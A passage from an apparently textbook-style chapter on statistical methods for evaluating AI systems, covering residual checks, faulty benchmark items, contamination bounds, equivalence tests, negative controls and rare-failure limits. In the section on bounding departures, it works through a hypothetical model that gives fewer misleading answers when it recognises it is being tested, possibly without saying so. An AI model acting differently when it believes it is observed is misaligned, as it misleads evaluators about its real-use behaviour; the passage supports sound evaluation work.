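Some departures are too small to detect in single questions but affect a whole group. Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions from before a model's training cutoff and 200 equally difficult ones from after it. The model answers 150 of the older questions correctly and 130 of the newer ones. The maximum likelihood estimate of its ability makes the expected total equal the actual 280, or 140 in each half, so the group residuals are +10 and −10. If p(1 − p) averages 0.18, each residual has a standard error of about 4.2 and is 2.4 standard errors from zero.

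If leaked questions explain the difference, the model's accuracy on unseen questions is 65% and its overall score of 70% is five points too high. This check requires estimating question difficulty from other models that had not seen the older questions. If all the models had seen them, the questions would appear easier and the residuals would be close to zero.

#### Correlations between residuals

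Under the Rasch model, ability is the only thing that connects a model's answers to different questions, so once the fit accounts for ability, the residuals of two questions should be almost uncorrelated across models. Psychometricians call this correlation Q3. A high value suggests that the two questions share something else, such as a passage of text or a special skill.

A benchmark with 1,000 questions has almost 500,000 pairs of questions, so analysts also use principal component analysis, which searches for patterns that many residuals share. Each pattern's eigenvalue is the amount of residual variation it accounts for, measured in questions, so a pattern with an eigenvalue of 3 accounts for as much variation as three average questions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Discovery*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, points out that the largest eigenvalue is above 1 even for pure noise. A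 value slightly above 1 is therefore not evidence of a second ability.

#### Comparison with simulated data

To learn what values chance alone produces, an analyst can simulate data in which the assumed model is true:

1. Calculate the probability of every answer from the fitted abilities and difficulties.
2. Draw a random set of right and wrong answers with those probabilities.
3. Refit the model to the simulated answers and calculate the same statistics.
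4. Repeat this several hundred times and see where the real values fall.

Refitting matters because the fit adapts to some of the random scatter, in the simulated data as in the real data.

Question 3 needs no simulation if the abilities and difficulty are taken as known, because five models can produce only 32 patterns of answers. If the question is sound, the probability of an outfit of 2.79 or more is about 3%, so about 30 of 1,000 sound questions like this one would look at least as bad. A high outfit is a reason to read the question, but it doesn't prove that the question is faulty.

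### A survey in which the misfit did not matter

Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, applied these checks to a survey in which 6,245 Korean adults rated their ability to do seven tasks on a computer and seven on a mobile device. Because the survey had four possible ratings instead of right and wrong answers, they fitted an extension of the Rasch model, separately for the computer and mobile tasks.

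For the computer tasks, the largest residual eigenvalue was 1.63, or 23% of the residual variation in seven questions. Under a common guideline, values above 1.5 are a warning. In data simulated from the fitted model, the largest eigenvalue averaged 1.21 and 95% of values lay between 1.20 and 1.24, so chance cannot explain the pattern. The pattern separated tasks such as setting up a device from malware scanning and writing documents. Two pairs of questions also exceeded 0.20 on an adjusted version of Q3, with values of 0.223 and 0.213. One pair was about hardware set-up and the other was about software set-up.

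Song and Hong then left out one question from each pair and repeated the analysis. This did not change their conclusions about whether the questions suited the respondents' skill levels or how well a language model's answers fitted the human scale. They kept a single ability for each set of tasks. This is a sensible way to deal with a small but definite misfit, although it justifies only the conclusions they rechecked. Comparing people's set-up skills with their writing skills, for example, could still be misleading.

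### Two audits of benchmark questions

Truong and colleagues used correlations instead of infit and outfit to find faulty questions. Under the Rasch model, success on one question should correlate positively with success on the others and with the total score, but a wrong answer key can make these correlations negative. The team took answers from 40 to 91 models per benchmark from the HELM leaderboard, ranked the questions by their average correlation with the rest, and had experts review the 50 most suspicious on each benchmark. The highest hit rate was 84%, or 42 faulty questions out of 50.

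Some faults would have been hard to find just by reading the question. One question in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, used "bird" as slang for a woman. Models that interpreted the word literally and wrote about birds scored better than those that interpreted it as slang.

A hit rate is useful only when compared with the share of faulty questions in the whole benchmark. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, earlier reviewers had found ambiguous wording or wrong answer keys in 88 of 997 questions. Truong and colleagues also counted grading faults, such as rejecting "$7.00" when the key was "$7". By this broader definition, about 30 of the first 100 questions were faulty, so a random sample of 50 would contain about 15 faulty questions. Their method therefore saves less work on such a benchmark than one would infer from the hit rate alone.

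Each of the team's three statistics missed some faulty questions that others found. The results improved with the number and variety of models, and the team recommends 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. A sound question can also fail the check if it requires a skill that otherwise strong models lack, because its correlation with the other questions may then be negative.

Land and Bikel analysed 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks and the answers of 114 models. They used a version of item response theory with four parameters per question, including the success rate that an arbitrarily strong model would reach. The method has three steps:

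1. Estimate the models' abilities from questions on which success broadly follows overall performance.
2. Fit each question twice with these abilities held fixed, once with a success rate that approaches 100% for very strong models and once with one that approaches 0%.
3. Flag the question if the second curve fits better.

The method flagged 874 questions. Of the 200 it ranked most suspicious, 95% had wrong keys. Of all 874, 81% had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged questions. But there were more than 20 times as many unflagged questions, so 3% of them is about 550 to 600 questions. The method therefore probably missed between 40% and 50% of the questions with either problem.

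Both hit rates depend on labels from other AI models. GPT-5.4 combined the verdicts of several strong models to decide whether each key was right. The method flags questions where strong models disagree with the key, so a mistake that strong models share would count as a successful detection. The 95% may therefore be too high. The human reviews by Truong and colleagues do not have this problem, but they covered far fewer questions.

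Ranking questions by how many of the ten best models disagreed with the answer key worked nearly as well, with a hit rate of 91.5% among the top 200. This method is simpler and requires no curve fitting, so an evaluator with a small budget can start with it.

### One ability for a whole leaderboard

The same approach can test whether one ability explains the scores on several benchmarks. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) examined the Hugging Face leaderboard, which ranked open models by their average score on six benchmarks. It measured fit with the RMSEA, which compares the observed relations between benchmark scores with those the fitted statistical model predicts. Fit is considered good when the RMSEA is below 0.05 and poor when it is 0.08 or more.

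| Leaderboard | Models | RMSEA with one ability | RMSEA after adding links between benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 3,792 | 0.304 | 0.209 (two links) |
| Version 2, raw scores | 1,543 | 0.134 | 0.057 (five links) |
| Version 2, corrected for guessing | 1,543 | 0.092 | 0.052 (four links) |

A single ability did not fully explain the scores in any of the three cases. In version 1, the residual correlation between MMLU and GSM8K was 0.40, probably because MMLU also contains mathematics. The residual correlation between HellaSwag, which tests common sense, and TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions, was −0.56.

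A residual correlation can look larger than its effect on the scores. Most of the variation in HellaSwag scores comes from the shared ability, so there is little residual variation to correlate. Federiakin's estimates imply that the residual correlation lowers the correlation between the two benchmarks' scores from about 0.61 to 0.46. The average score is still a reasonable rough summary, and a strong general ability appears in all his analyses. But the order of two similar models may depend on how many mathematics questions the leaderboard includes.

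Fits like this one assume that the models are independent. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) state this assumption explicitly for their own method in *Latency-Response Theory Model*. But many language models share training data or are modified copies of one another, so thousands of them may provide much less information than the same number of independent models would. Land and Bikel dealt with this by choosing models so that no two had closely matching patterns of right and wrong answers.

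### Residuals of AI judges

Evaluators often assume that a language model's error rate is the same for every answer it grades. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) looked at where judges' scores depart from a fitted model. Eight people and 17 small open models scored 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 for consistency, coherence, relevance and fluency. Their extension of the Rasch model predicts each score from the quality of the summary, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of getting a high score on that criterion. They fitted it to the human and AI scores separately.

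For each summary and criterion, they averaged the absolute residuals over the judges and called the result residual hardness. It is high where scores remain erratic after the model has allowed for strict and lenient judges. Human and AI estimates of quality correlated at 0.37, but their residual hardness correlated at only 0.15. The AI judges were especially erratic on consistency, which requires checking a summary against the article. On that criterion, 74.7% of their cases were above their overall median hardness, compared with 50.8% for people. On coherence, 34.8% of the AI judges' cases were above it, compared with 57.3% for people.

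The correlation in hardness is probably weak partly because an average over eight people is noisy. Noise is a less likely explanation for the differences between the criteria, because each figure covers 1,600 cases. An evaluator who calibrates a judge on coherence should therefore not assume that its error rates apply to consistency. The judges had at most 14 billion parameters, so the pattern may be different for larger ones.

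### A shift shared by all questions leaves no residual

Suppose a departure raises the log-odds of success by the same amount c on every question. A model with ability θ then succeeds with the probability that the Rasch model predicts for ability θ + c. The fit estimates its ability as θ + c, and the residuals are the same as for a model that really is that strong. The underlying reason, which Land and Bikel mention, is that adding a constant to all abilities and all difficulties leaves the probability of the data unchanged.

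The same happens with single questions and judges. If a wrong answer key makes every model fail a question, the question looks hard. Land and Bikel had to leave 1,685 questions out of their main analysis because every generative model gave the same answer. If all 17 judges score summaries one point too high, the fit treats the judges as lenient or the summaries as better, and the residual hardness doesn't change.

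Song and Hong's survey contains a large shift of this kind. They also had a language model answer the questions as 1,300 invented people who matched the Korean population in age, sex, region and education. On the human scale, the invented people rated their computer skills 2.42 logits higher on average than real people did. But when the researchers fitted the measurement model to the AI answers alone, after merging the two lowest ratings, no question had an infit of 1.30 or more, their threshold for reviewing a question. They could measure the shift only because they had human answers to the same questions.

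Few departures are exactly constant in log-odds, so some show up faintly in the residuals. If a judge accepts 10% of wrong answers, a success rate of 90% rises to 91%, but one of 10% rises to 19%. Under the Rasch model, this appears as more successes on hard questions than predicted. However, a model with a floor for lucky guesses would fit these data perfectly, because a 10% chance of guessing correctly raises the success rate by the same formula. More flexible models can therefore absorb a departure into their extra parameters, leaving no sign of it in the residuals.

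### In large samples, any misfit is significant

No simple model is exactly right, so a test with enough data will always reject it. If the z values are roughly normal, the standard error of an outfit is about √(2/n) for n answers. An outfit of 1.05 is an equally small misfit with 100 answers or 10,000, but it is 0.35 standard errors above its expected value in the first case and 3.5 in the second.

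Linacre gives the same warning about large samples, which is why Song and Hong reported infit values instead of significance tests. In their human data, three questions had infit values above 1.1, a stricter threshold for large samples, but none reached 1.30. Federiakin reported a significance test of overall fit but did not base decisions on it.

Evaluators should state how large the misfit is, preferably by its effect on the headline result. They can refit the statistical model without the flagged questions, as Song and Hong did, and report how many points the score or the gap between two AI models changes. A non-significant result from a small sample does not prove that the statistical model fits. Evaluators should use an equivalence test to assess that.

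### Freedman's objection to general tests

David Freedman (2009) argues in *Diagnostics Cannot Have Much Power Against General Alternatives* that no single test can work well against every possible failure of an assumed model. Tests of a model's assumptions have power only against a limited class of alternatives, unless the analyst adds further assumptions. He shows, for example, that no test of independence has power against every possible form of dependence. He also finds that tests generally lack the power to tell whether independent observations come from the same distribution or from different ones.

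A benchmark with 1,000 questions illustrates the second problem. The assumed model is that a language model has an 80% chance of success on every question, independently of the others. The alternative is that every result is fixed in advance, so the language model always succeeds on some questions and always fails the others. Suppose somebody picks one of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to fix the results at random, by independently making each question a certain success with probability 80% and a certain failure otherwise. The results then have exactly the same distribution as under the assumed model, so a test with a 5% false alarm rate will detect these alternatives only 5% of the time on average. It can detect some of them more often only by detecting others less often.

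Freedman concludes that analysts cannot infer the basic assumptions of regression models from the data, and that uncertainty about the model is hard to resolve without external calibration. In the benchmark example, a better test of the old data would not show whether the results are fixed, but new data from running every question a second time would, since fixed results would repeat exactly.

Evaluators can test for each departure they have listed by looking for the pattern it predicts in the residuals. A test for one specific pattern is much more powerful than a general test. If a departure's predicted pattern is three standard errors in size, a test for that pattern alone detects it about 85% of the time, while a general test for 100 unrelated patterns at once detects it about 16% of the time.

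Testing for several departures also makes a false alarm more likely. With seven independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 30%. Requiring a p-value below 0.7% in each test lowers this chance to about 5% but reduces each test's power. The evaluator should choose the patterns before looking at the residuals, because an evaluator who searches through enough groups of questions will find one that stands out by chance.

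## Bounding a departure by the absence of its predicted effect

If evaluators look for a departure's predicted effect and do not find it, they can calculate how large the departure could still be. This limit depends on how precise the measurement is and how strongly the departure affects what they measured.

### The bound and its conditions

Suppose a departure of size d produces an effect of at least k × d somewhere other than in the headline result. The evaluator measures this effect and calculates u, the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. In 95% of repeated measurements, u is at least as large as the true effect, so that

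kd ≤ true effect ≤ u

and therefore

d ≤ u/k

If each unit of the departure shifts the headline result by s, the shift is at most su/k.

The bound depends on four conditions:

- The evaluator knows k, or at least a lower limit for it. An overestimate of k makes the bound too tight.
- Nothing cancels the effect. If the leaked questions in a benchmark happen to be harder than the new ones, for example, the model's accuracy may be the same on both.
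- The measurement can register the effect. A small sample does no harm here, because it makes u large. But a search for exact copies of test questions in the training data may find nothing, and give a very small u, even though the model has seen paraphrases.
- The departure is no larger where the evaluator uses the result than where they measured the effect.

The values of k and s can be very different. Suppose a model behaves better when it recognises a test. It gives misleading answers to 30% of a set of test prompts, and its written reasoning suggests that it recognised 60% of the 1,000 prompts as tests. The evaluator then writes another 1,000 prompts that look more like real use. The model recognises 40% of these as tests and gives misleading answers to 31%. The one-point increase is not statistically significant, and its upper limit is 4.4 points.

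This is less reassuring than it looks because the new prompts reduced recognition by only 20 percentage points. If recognising a test lowers the model's rate of misleading answers by d, the predicted difference between the two sets is 0.2d, so d could be as large as 4.4/0.2 = 22 points. Recognition affected 60% of the original prompts, so s is 0.6 and the original result could be 13 points too low. The rate in real use, where there is no test to recognise, could therefore be about 43%. If the model also recognises tests without mentioning it, the evaluator's value for k is unreliable too.

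### Memorised test items

Suppose a model answers 81% of 400 public benchmark items correctly, and 80% of 400 new items that nobody has published. If the two sets are equally difficult, the expected difference is the inflation, the extra accuracy due to memorised items. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.81 × 0.19/400 + 0.80 × 0.20/400) = 0.028

so the one-sided 95% limit on the inflation is 1 + 1.645 × 2.8 = 5.6 points.

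If the model always answers memorised items correctly, memorisation raises its chance of success on each one from 80% to 100%. A memorised share d therefore inflates the score by 20d points, and the largest possible share is 5.6/20 = 28%. If the model gets only 90% of memorised items right, the gain per item, k, falls to 10 points and the limit doubles to 56%.

This calculation treats the 80% as exact. We can instead compare failures, because memorisation removes a share d of them. The model failed 76 public items and 80 new ones, a ratio of 0.95 with a lower limit of 0.75, so at most 25% of the public items are memorised. This limit is slightly lower because an error in the 80% shifts the inflation and k in the same direction, so it partly cancels out in the ratio.

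An evaluator who only wants to correct the public score needs only the 5.6-point figure. Applying the result to another benchmark requires the memorised share. For example, if the model scores 40% on a harder benchmark from the same website, and up to 28% of those items are memorised too, the inflation there could reach 0.28 × 60 ≈ 17 points. This relies on the fourth condition, which would fail if people discuss the harder questions more often online.

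#### Unequal difficulty

The new items may be easier than the public ones, which would hide some of the inflation. To allow for a difference of up to two points, the evaluator adds two points to the limit. The model's accuracy on the public items without memorisation could then be as low as 78%, so k rises to 22 points. The table assumes that the observed accuracies stay at 81% and 80%.

| Items in each set | Limit on the inflation, equal difficulty (points) | Largest memorised share, equal difficulty | Largest memorised share, new items up to two points easier |
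|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 5.6 | 28% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 20% | 27% |
| 5,000 | 2.3 | 11.5% | 20% |
| 20,000 | 1.7 | 8% | 17% |

Even with unlimited items, the last column would not fall below 14%. Beyond a few thousand items, the evaluator gains more by measuring the difference in difficulty than by adding items.

Two projects from 2024 handled this problem differently. For GSM1k, researchers at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new school mathematics problems and matched them to GSM8K on features such as human solve rate and number of solution steps. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, while many of the strongest models showed little sign of a drop. ConStat, a statistical method, uses reference models to estimate the expected gap between two benchmarks, then tests whether a model's actual gap is larger.

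A small gap is weaker evidence about memorisation when the model is very accurate. If a model solves 95% of about 1,300 old problems and 95% of 1,200 new ones, the limit on the inflation is 1.4 points. But k is only five points, so the model could have memorised up to 29% of the old problems and its score on them would still be nearly right.

### METR's private tasks

METR made a similar comparison for its time horizons in March 2026. Problem statements and solutions are public for 34 of the 228 tasks in its suite, with a request not to train on them. METR recalculated the horizons without these tasks. Most 50% horizons rose or fell by 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The 80% horizons generally changed more, and many recent models did somewhat worse without the public tasks.

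Almost all of the fall for Claude Opus 4.6 came from five public tasks in the suite from RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, failed at least some attempts at four of them, with success rates of 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 had success rates of 100%, 100%, 86% and 100% on the same four tasks.

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR notes that the RE-Bench tasks are about optimisation and that Claude Opus 4.6 performs particularly well on such tasks in general, including others that Anthropic used. METR suspects the fall simply shows how much a few tasks can affect a time horizon.

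This explanation is plausible, but the comparison cannot confirm it. The suite has no private RE-Bench tasks, so leaving out the public tasks removes a whole type of task along with any that the model memorised. A better comparison would use new, private optimisation tasks of similar length. If Claude Opus 4.6 does equally well on those, memorisation is not needed to explain its results.

The small changes for the other models are not strong evidence against memorisation either, because METR does not report how far memorisation would have moved their horizons. An evaluator could estimate this by counting every public task as a pass and refitting the curve. If a model's horizon hardly changes even then, k is close to zero and the comparison gives almost no evidence about whether the model memorised the tasks.

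### Equivalence tests

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that there is no difference, so a small study can easily "pass" it. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the difference is at least as large as a margin fixed in advance. The evaluator concludes that it is smaller only if the data contradict that assumption. In practice, this means checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. (A 90% interval corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end.)

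A tipping point makes a good margin. If a model leads by three points and only that model could have memorised the public items, an inflation of three points would explain the whole lead. With 400 items in each set, the 90% interval for the difference between public and new items runs from −3.6 to 5.6 points, so the test fails. With 5,000 items in each set, it runs from −0.3 to 2.3, and the evaluator can conclude the inflation is below three points.

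A difference can also be statistically significant and still pass. With 20,000 items in each set, a one-point difference is significantly different from zero but well within a three-point margin.

Equivalence tests need a lot of data. At an accuracy of 80%, about 3,000 items in each set give an 80% chance of passing with a three-point margin if the true difference is zero. An evaluator who cannot write that many new items can report the upper limit instead and let readers compare it with their own margin. When only inflation matters, the evaluator only needs to check whether the upper limit is below the margin, which statisticians call a non-inferiority test.

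### Negative controls

A negative control is a measurement that should show no effect if the assumptions hold, but would show one if the suspected departure were present. *A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology* (Shi, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2020) describes a study of flu vaccination in elderly people. Vaccinated people had an 18% lower risk of hospitalisation for influenza after the flu season. They also had a 17% lower risk of hospitalisation for injuries, which a flu vaccine cannot prevent. The researchers concluded that the analysis had not fully corrected for other differences between vaccinated and unvaccinated people, such as how they look after their health.

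Shi and colleagues recommend checking three things before using a negative control: that the treatment does not affect the control outcome, that the suspected bias affects it in a comparable way, and that it is common enough to reveal the bias. The second check concerns k and the third concerns u.

Such a control could be used in the comparison of two versions of an assistant, where users of the new version reported 1.5 times as many harmful answers. Users of the new version may be quicker to report problems of any kind. If so, they should also complain more about billing, which the version does not affect. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 users in each group complain about billing. The ratio is 1, with an upper limit of 1.16. If readiness to report affects both kinds of complaint by the same factor, that factor is at most 1.16, and correcting for it would lower the ratio for harmful answers from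 1.5 to no less than 1.29.

But people may complain about billing for financial reasons that have little to do with how readily they report an answer. If readiness to report affects billing complaints only half as strongly on a logarithmic scale, the limit becomes 1.16², or about 1.34, and the ratio could fall to 1.12. Neither figure accounts for chance variation in the 1.5.

Some negative controls rely on the order of events. Air pollution researchers use future pollution, which cannot affect people's health today. Similarly, a language model whose training ended before anyone published either the public or the new items cannot have memorised them. If the model does better on the new items, they are probably easier, and the evaluator can use the upper limit on that gap as the allowance for unequal difficulty.

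#### Several controls at once

One control may miss a departure that affects only the main result. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity to Unobserved Confounding in Studies with Factor-structured Outcomes*, study several outcomes that share hidden causes. Under their assumptions, a single unknown number, the share of the treatment's variation that the hidden causes explain, limits the bias in every outcome. Outcomes that the treatment is known not to affect further narrow the range of possible bias.

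The method requires each hidden cause to influence at least three outcomes. With two or more hidden causes, a control can also show no effect because the causes cancel each other in the control, even though they add up in the main outcome. An evaluator is therefore safer with several different controls than with a single very precise one.

With many controls, an analyst can also estimate how large a typical bias is. Tian, Pratt and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Impact of Instrumental Variables in Propensity Score Models*, compared two blood thinners, dabigatran and warfarin, in records of about 77,000 patients. They selected 49 outcomes on which the two drugs should not differ, so the logarithm of the hazard ratio (the ratio of the two groups' risks over time) should be zero for each. Without adjustment for differences between patients, the logarithm averaged −0.173, equivalent to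 a 16% lower risk with dabigatran. After they matched patients on all recorded characteristics, it averaged −0.013, or about a 1% lower risk.

The spread of bias across controls matters as much as the average, since the main outcome may resemble the most biased control. In the unadjusted analysis, the standard deviation of the bias was 0.229, larger than the average. Evaluators could collect similar data by comparing two identical copies of a model under different names, in different months or with different groups of users, since any consistent difference would come from the evaluation.

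### Positive controls

A negative control that shows no effect is informative only if it would have shown one had the departure been present. Evaluators can check this with a positive control, a departure of known size that they introduce on purpose. For memorised items, they could train a copy of the model on 100 of the 400 public items and repeat the comparison. If the copy answers 92% of those 100 items correctly instead of 80%, k is 12 points, and the limit on the memorised share in the original model rises from 28% to 5.6/12 = 47%.

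The result depends on how closely the artificial departure resembles the real one. Training many times on exact copies of the items probably has a stronger effect than training on a single paraphrase from a web page, so k from such a test may be too high and the bound too tight. It is better to repeat the test with weaker exposure, such as one pass over paraphrased items, and use the lowest realistic value of k.

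Tian and colleagues found that positive and negative controls can favour different methods. For positive controls, they simulated outcomes with known hazard ratios in the same patient records. The least biased method on these controls adjusted only for characteristics that predicted bleeding, the study's main outcome. With a true hazard ratio of 4, its bias was −0.006, compared with 0.026 for the method that used all characteristics. But it did much worse on the 49 negative controls, averaging −0.089 compared with −0.013.

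Unlike the negative controls, which came from real patients, the simulated outcomes depended only on recorded characteristics, so they could not reveal bias from anything the records left out. Characteristics that predict bleeding may also be a poor choice for adjusting 49 other outcomes, which could explain part of the difference. A positive control shows that a method can detect or correct the departure the evaluator introduced, but not that it can handle others.

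### Checking earlier periods

Evaluators of deployed systems can also use data from before a change. Suppose a company gives paying users a new version of an assistant in June, while free users keep the old one. The table gives the monthly percentage-point change in the share of users who report a harmful answer.

| Month | Paying users | Free users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | +0.1 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
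| April | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| May | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| June | +2.4 | +1.5 | +0.9 |

Reports from paying users rose by 2.4 points in June, but reports from free users, who did not have the new version, rose by 1.5 points. The difference-in-differences method subtracts the second change from the first and attributes the remaining 0.9 points to the new version. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups' reports would have changed equally without the new version. If those changes would have differed, the estimate is biased by the difference between them.

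Nobody can observe what paying users would have reported in June with the old version. Analysts therefore commonly check whether the two groups changed in parallel beforehand. If they find no significant difference, they treat that as support for the assumption that the groups would have kept changing in parallel with the old version.

Changes that were parallel in the past may not stay parallel. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2023) repeats an example from Kahn-Lang and Lang: boys and girls grow at a similar rate until about 13 and then diverge, but this does not mean that bar mitzvahs make boys taller. The example fails the fourth condition because the departure is larger where the result is used.

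### Roth's warning about passed tests

A test of earlier periods can also miss a difference that was already there. *Pre-test with Caution* (Roth, 2020) considers a case with one period before the change and one after, in which the two groups drift apart by two standard errors per period and the change has no effect. The difference in the earlier period is significant only about half the time, so the data pass the test the other half. Overall, the 95% confidence interval for the effect misses the true value of zero about half the time.

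The bias can even be larger among datasets that pass. The estimate of the earlier drift ends at the last month before the change, and the estimate of the later rise starts there. If the treated group's value is low in that month, the earlier upward drift looks flatter, which makes the data more likely to pass, and the later rise looks steeper. In Roth's example, the expected bias is two standard errors over all datasets but about 2.4 among those that pass.

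This extra bias arises because the two estimates share some noise. An evaluator can reduce it by using one random half of the users for the test and the other half for the estimate. Splitting the users does not help with a temporary dip that affected all paying users in May, and it increases the random error in both the test and the estimate.

Roth also ran simulations based on papers in three leading economics journals, using a steady drift that the usual test would detect only half the time. In many of the papers, this drift would have produced a bias about as large as the reported effect. In the median paper, it made the 95% intervals miss the true average effect about half the time.

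The comparison of memorised items has the same weakness. With 400 items in each set, an ordinary two-sided test would miss an inflation of 5.5 points about half the time. Readers can see this weakness if evaluators report the upper limit of 5.6 points, but not if they report only "no significant difference".

Equivalence tests address the low power. Roth and colleagues describe versions that assume a large earlier difference unless the data show otherwise. If the true difference is at least as large as the margin, the analyst will wrongly conclude that it is small at most 5% of the time. *Nothing to see here?* (2018) proposes a version that applies the margin to the headline result. The analyst fits a second model that allows the groups' trends to differ in a more complex way, reports its estimate and tests whether it is within a set distance of the simpler model's estimate. Results from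 applying this method to four datasets on an American law that let young adults stay on their parents' health insurance indicated that the gains in coverage may have been smaller than previously thought.

Roth and colleagues point out that passing an equivalence test does not make the usual confidence interval valid, because a small difference may remain and bias the result. Equivalence testing also gives the analyst no procedure to follow if the test fails.

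### Rambachan and Roth's bound

Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, replace the pass-or-fail test with a limit on the bias. In one version, the bias after the change is at most M times the largest difference in any earlier period. If D is the difference-in-differences estimate and V is the largest earlier difference, the true effect lies between

D − MV and D + MV

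For the assistant, D is 0.9 and V is 0.3. With M = 1 the effect is between 0.6 and 1.2 points, and with M = 2 it is between 0.3 and 1.5. The range first includes zero at M = 3, which is the tipping point. A critic who thinks the new version had no effect would have to believe that the two groups differed three times as much in June as in any of the previous three months.

This is the bound u/k with k = 1/M, because a bias of size d after the change implies an earlier difference of at least d/M. The analyst assumes k here instead of measuring it, so the method works best as a sensitivity analysis over several values of M.

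The example treats the monthly differences as exact. With real data, Rambachan and Roth's confidence intervals allow for chance in both the earlier differences and the final estimate, so noisy early data tend to widen the intervals, whereas they make an ordinary test easier to pass.

The plausible values of M depend on what else happened at the time. Roth and colleagues give the example of a conclusion that holds up to M = 2, which is robust if conditions were stable but less so if the change coincided with a recession worse than anything in the earlier data. For the assistant, three quiet months would be a poor guide if the company also moved its report button in June. If the groups were already drifting apart steadily, the analyst can use another version from Rambachan and Roth, which extends that drift in a straight line and limits how far the later difference can deviate from the line.

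### Leavitt's criticism

In the assistant example, reports from free users changed by at most 0.3 points a month until June, when they rose by 1.5 points. If something affected everybody, such as a news story about harmful answers, free users' reports are a good guide to how paying users' reports would have changed without the new version. If something affected only free users, such as a new reporting form, subtracting their rise is a mistake. If paying users' reports had instead repeated their own May change, they would have fallen by 0.1 points, so the effect of the new version would be 2.5 points instead of 0.9. Rambachan and Roth's range has the same width in both cases, because its width depends only on the earlier differences between the groups.

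In *Beyond Pretrends*, Leavitt (2026) criticises bounds based only on earlier periods for this reason. He proposes measuring the departure against the largest gap between the comparison group's change after the event and any earlier change in either group. For the assistant, this gap is 1.5 − (−0.1) = 1.6 points, so the tipping point for M drops from 3 to 0.9/1.6 = 0.56.

His real example is apartheid-era South Africa, where the supply of foreign mine workers fell sharply in the mid-1970s and mines hired more Black South Africans. He asks whether this increased support for parties to the right of the ruling National Party, comparing 14 electoral districts that had gold mines with 139 that had none. After the hiring change, these parties' vote share rose by 21.8 points in the mining districts and 11.3 points in the others, so he estimates an effect of about 11 points. In earlier elections,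 the changes in the two groups had differed by three points at most.

| Yardstick for the bias | M at which the range includes zero | The same, allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Largest earlier difference between the groups | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Leavitt's yardstick | 0.71 | 0.41 |

Leavitt stresses that a low value does not make parallel trends less plausible. The Soweto uprising of 1976 may have pushed white voters to the right in both kinds of district, and if it did, subtracting the rise in the other districts is correct. His yardstick measures how much the conclusion depends on that explanation. The voting data cannot show whether the explanation is right.

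The low value also exaggerates the doubt about whether there was any effect. The range extends equally in both directions, but every earlier change in his data is smaller than the 11.3 points that the method subtracts. Subtracting any of them instead would give a larger effect, between about 18 and 25 points. His analysis therefore leaves the size of the effect more uncertain than its existence, and the same is true for the assistant.

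A second comparison group can help when the first one changes abruptly. Roth and colleagues describe a method that assumes the treated group's change without treatment would have been between the changes in two untreated groups. Suppose the company's business customers also kept the old version, and their reports rose by 1.1 points in June. A new form for free users would not explain that rise, so a shared cause becomes more likely. If paying users' reports would have risen by 1.1 to 1.5 points anyway, the new version added 0.9 to 1.3 points.

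## What a clean result shows when the effect is rare

Some failures are so rare that an evaluation may not contain any. Suppose an evaluator sends a model 520 dangerous requests and gets no harmful answers. The usual 95% interval is uninformative here because its standard error is zero when the observed share is zero. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, compared this interval with several alternatives in simulations and found it to be one of the least accurate. The exact interval always has at least its stated coverage, and its upper limit has a simple formula when there are no failures.

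### The rule of three

If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the probability of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% limit is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

For 520 trials the rule gives a limit of 0.58%, and the exact formula gives 0.57%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. They advised using it for more than 30 cases. At 30 cases the rule gives 10%, and the exact formula gives 9.5%.

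The limit is not an estimate of the rate. Guidance on drug safety uses the rule to assign a frequency to side effects that doctors reported only after a drug was on the market. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make a side effect look more common than it is. A Bayesian estimate requires a prior, an assumption about which rates were plausible before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting advice. For example, after 520 clean trials, two common neutral priors give average rates of 0.19% and 0.10%.

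Limits for several kinds of failure need a further adjustment. If an evaluator tests each of 20 harm categories with its own 520 prompts and wants 95% confidence that all 20 limits hold at once, each limit rises from 0.57% to about 1.15%. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) deals with this problem of many unobserved events.

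### How far a clean result changes the odds

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how strongly a clean result favours an acceptable failure rate p₀ over a higher rate p₁. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower rate:

Λ = ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))ⁿ ≈ exp(−n(p₁ − p₀))

The new odds of the higher rate are the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio Λ. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 divides them by ten.

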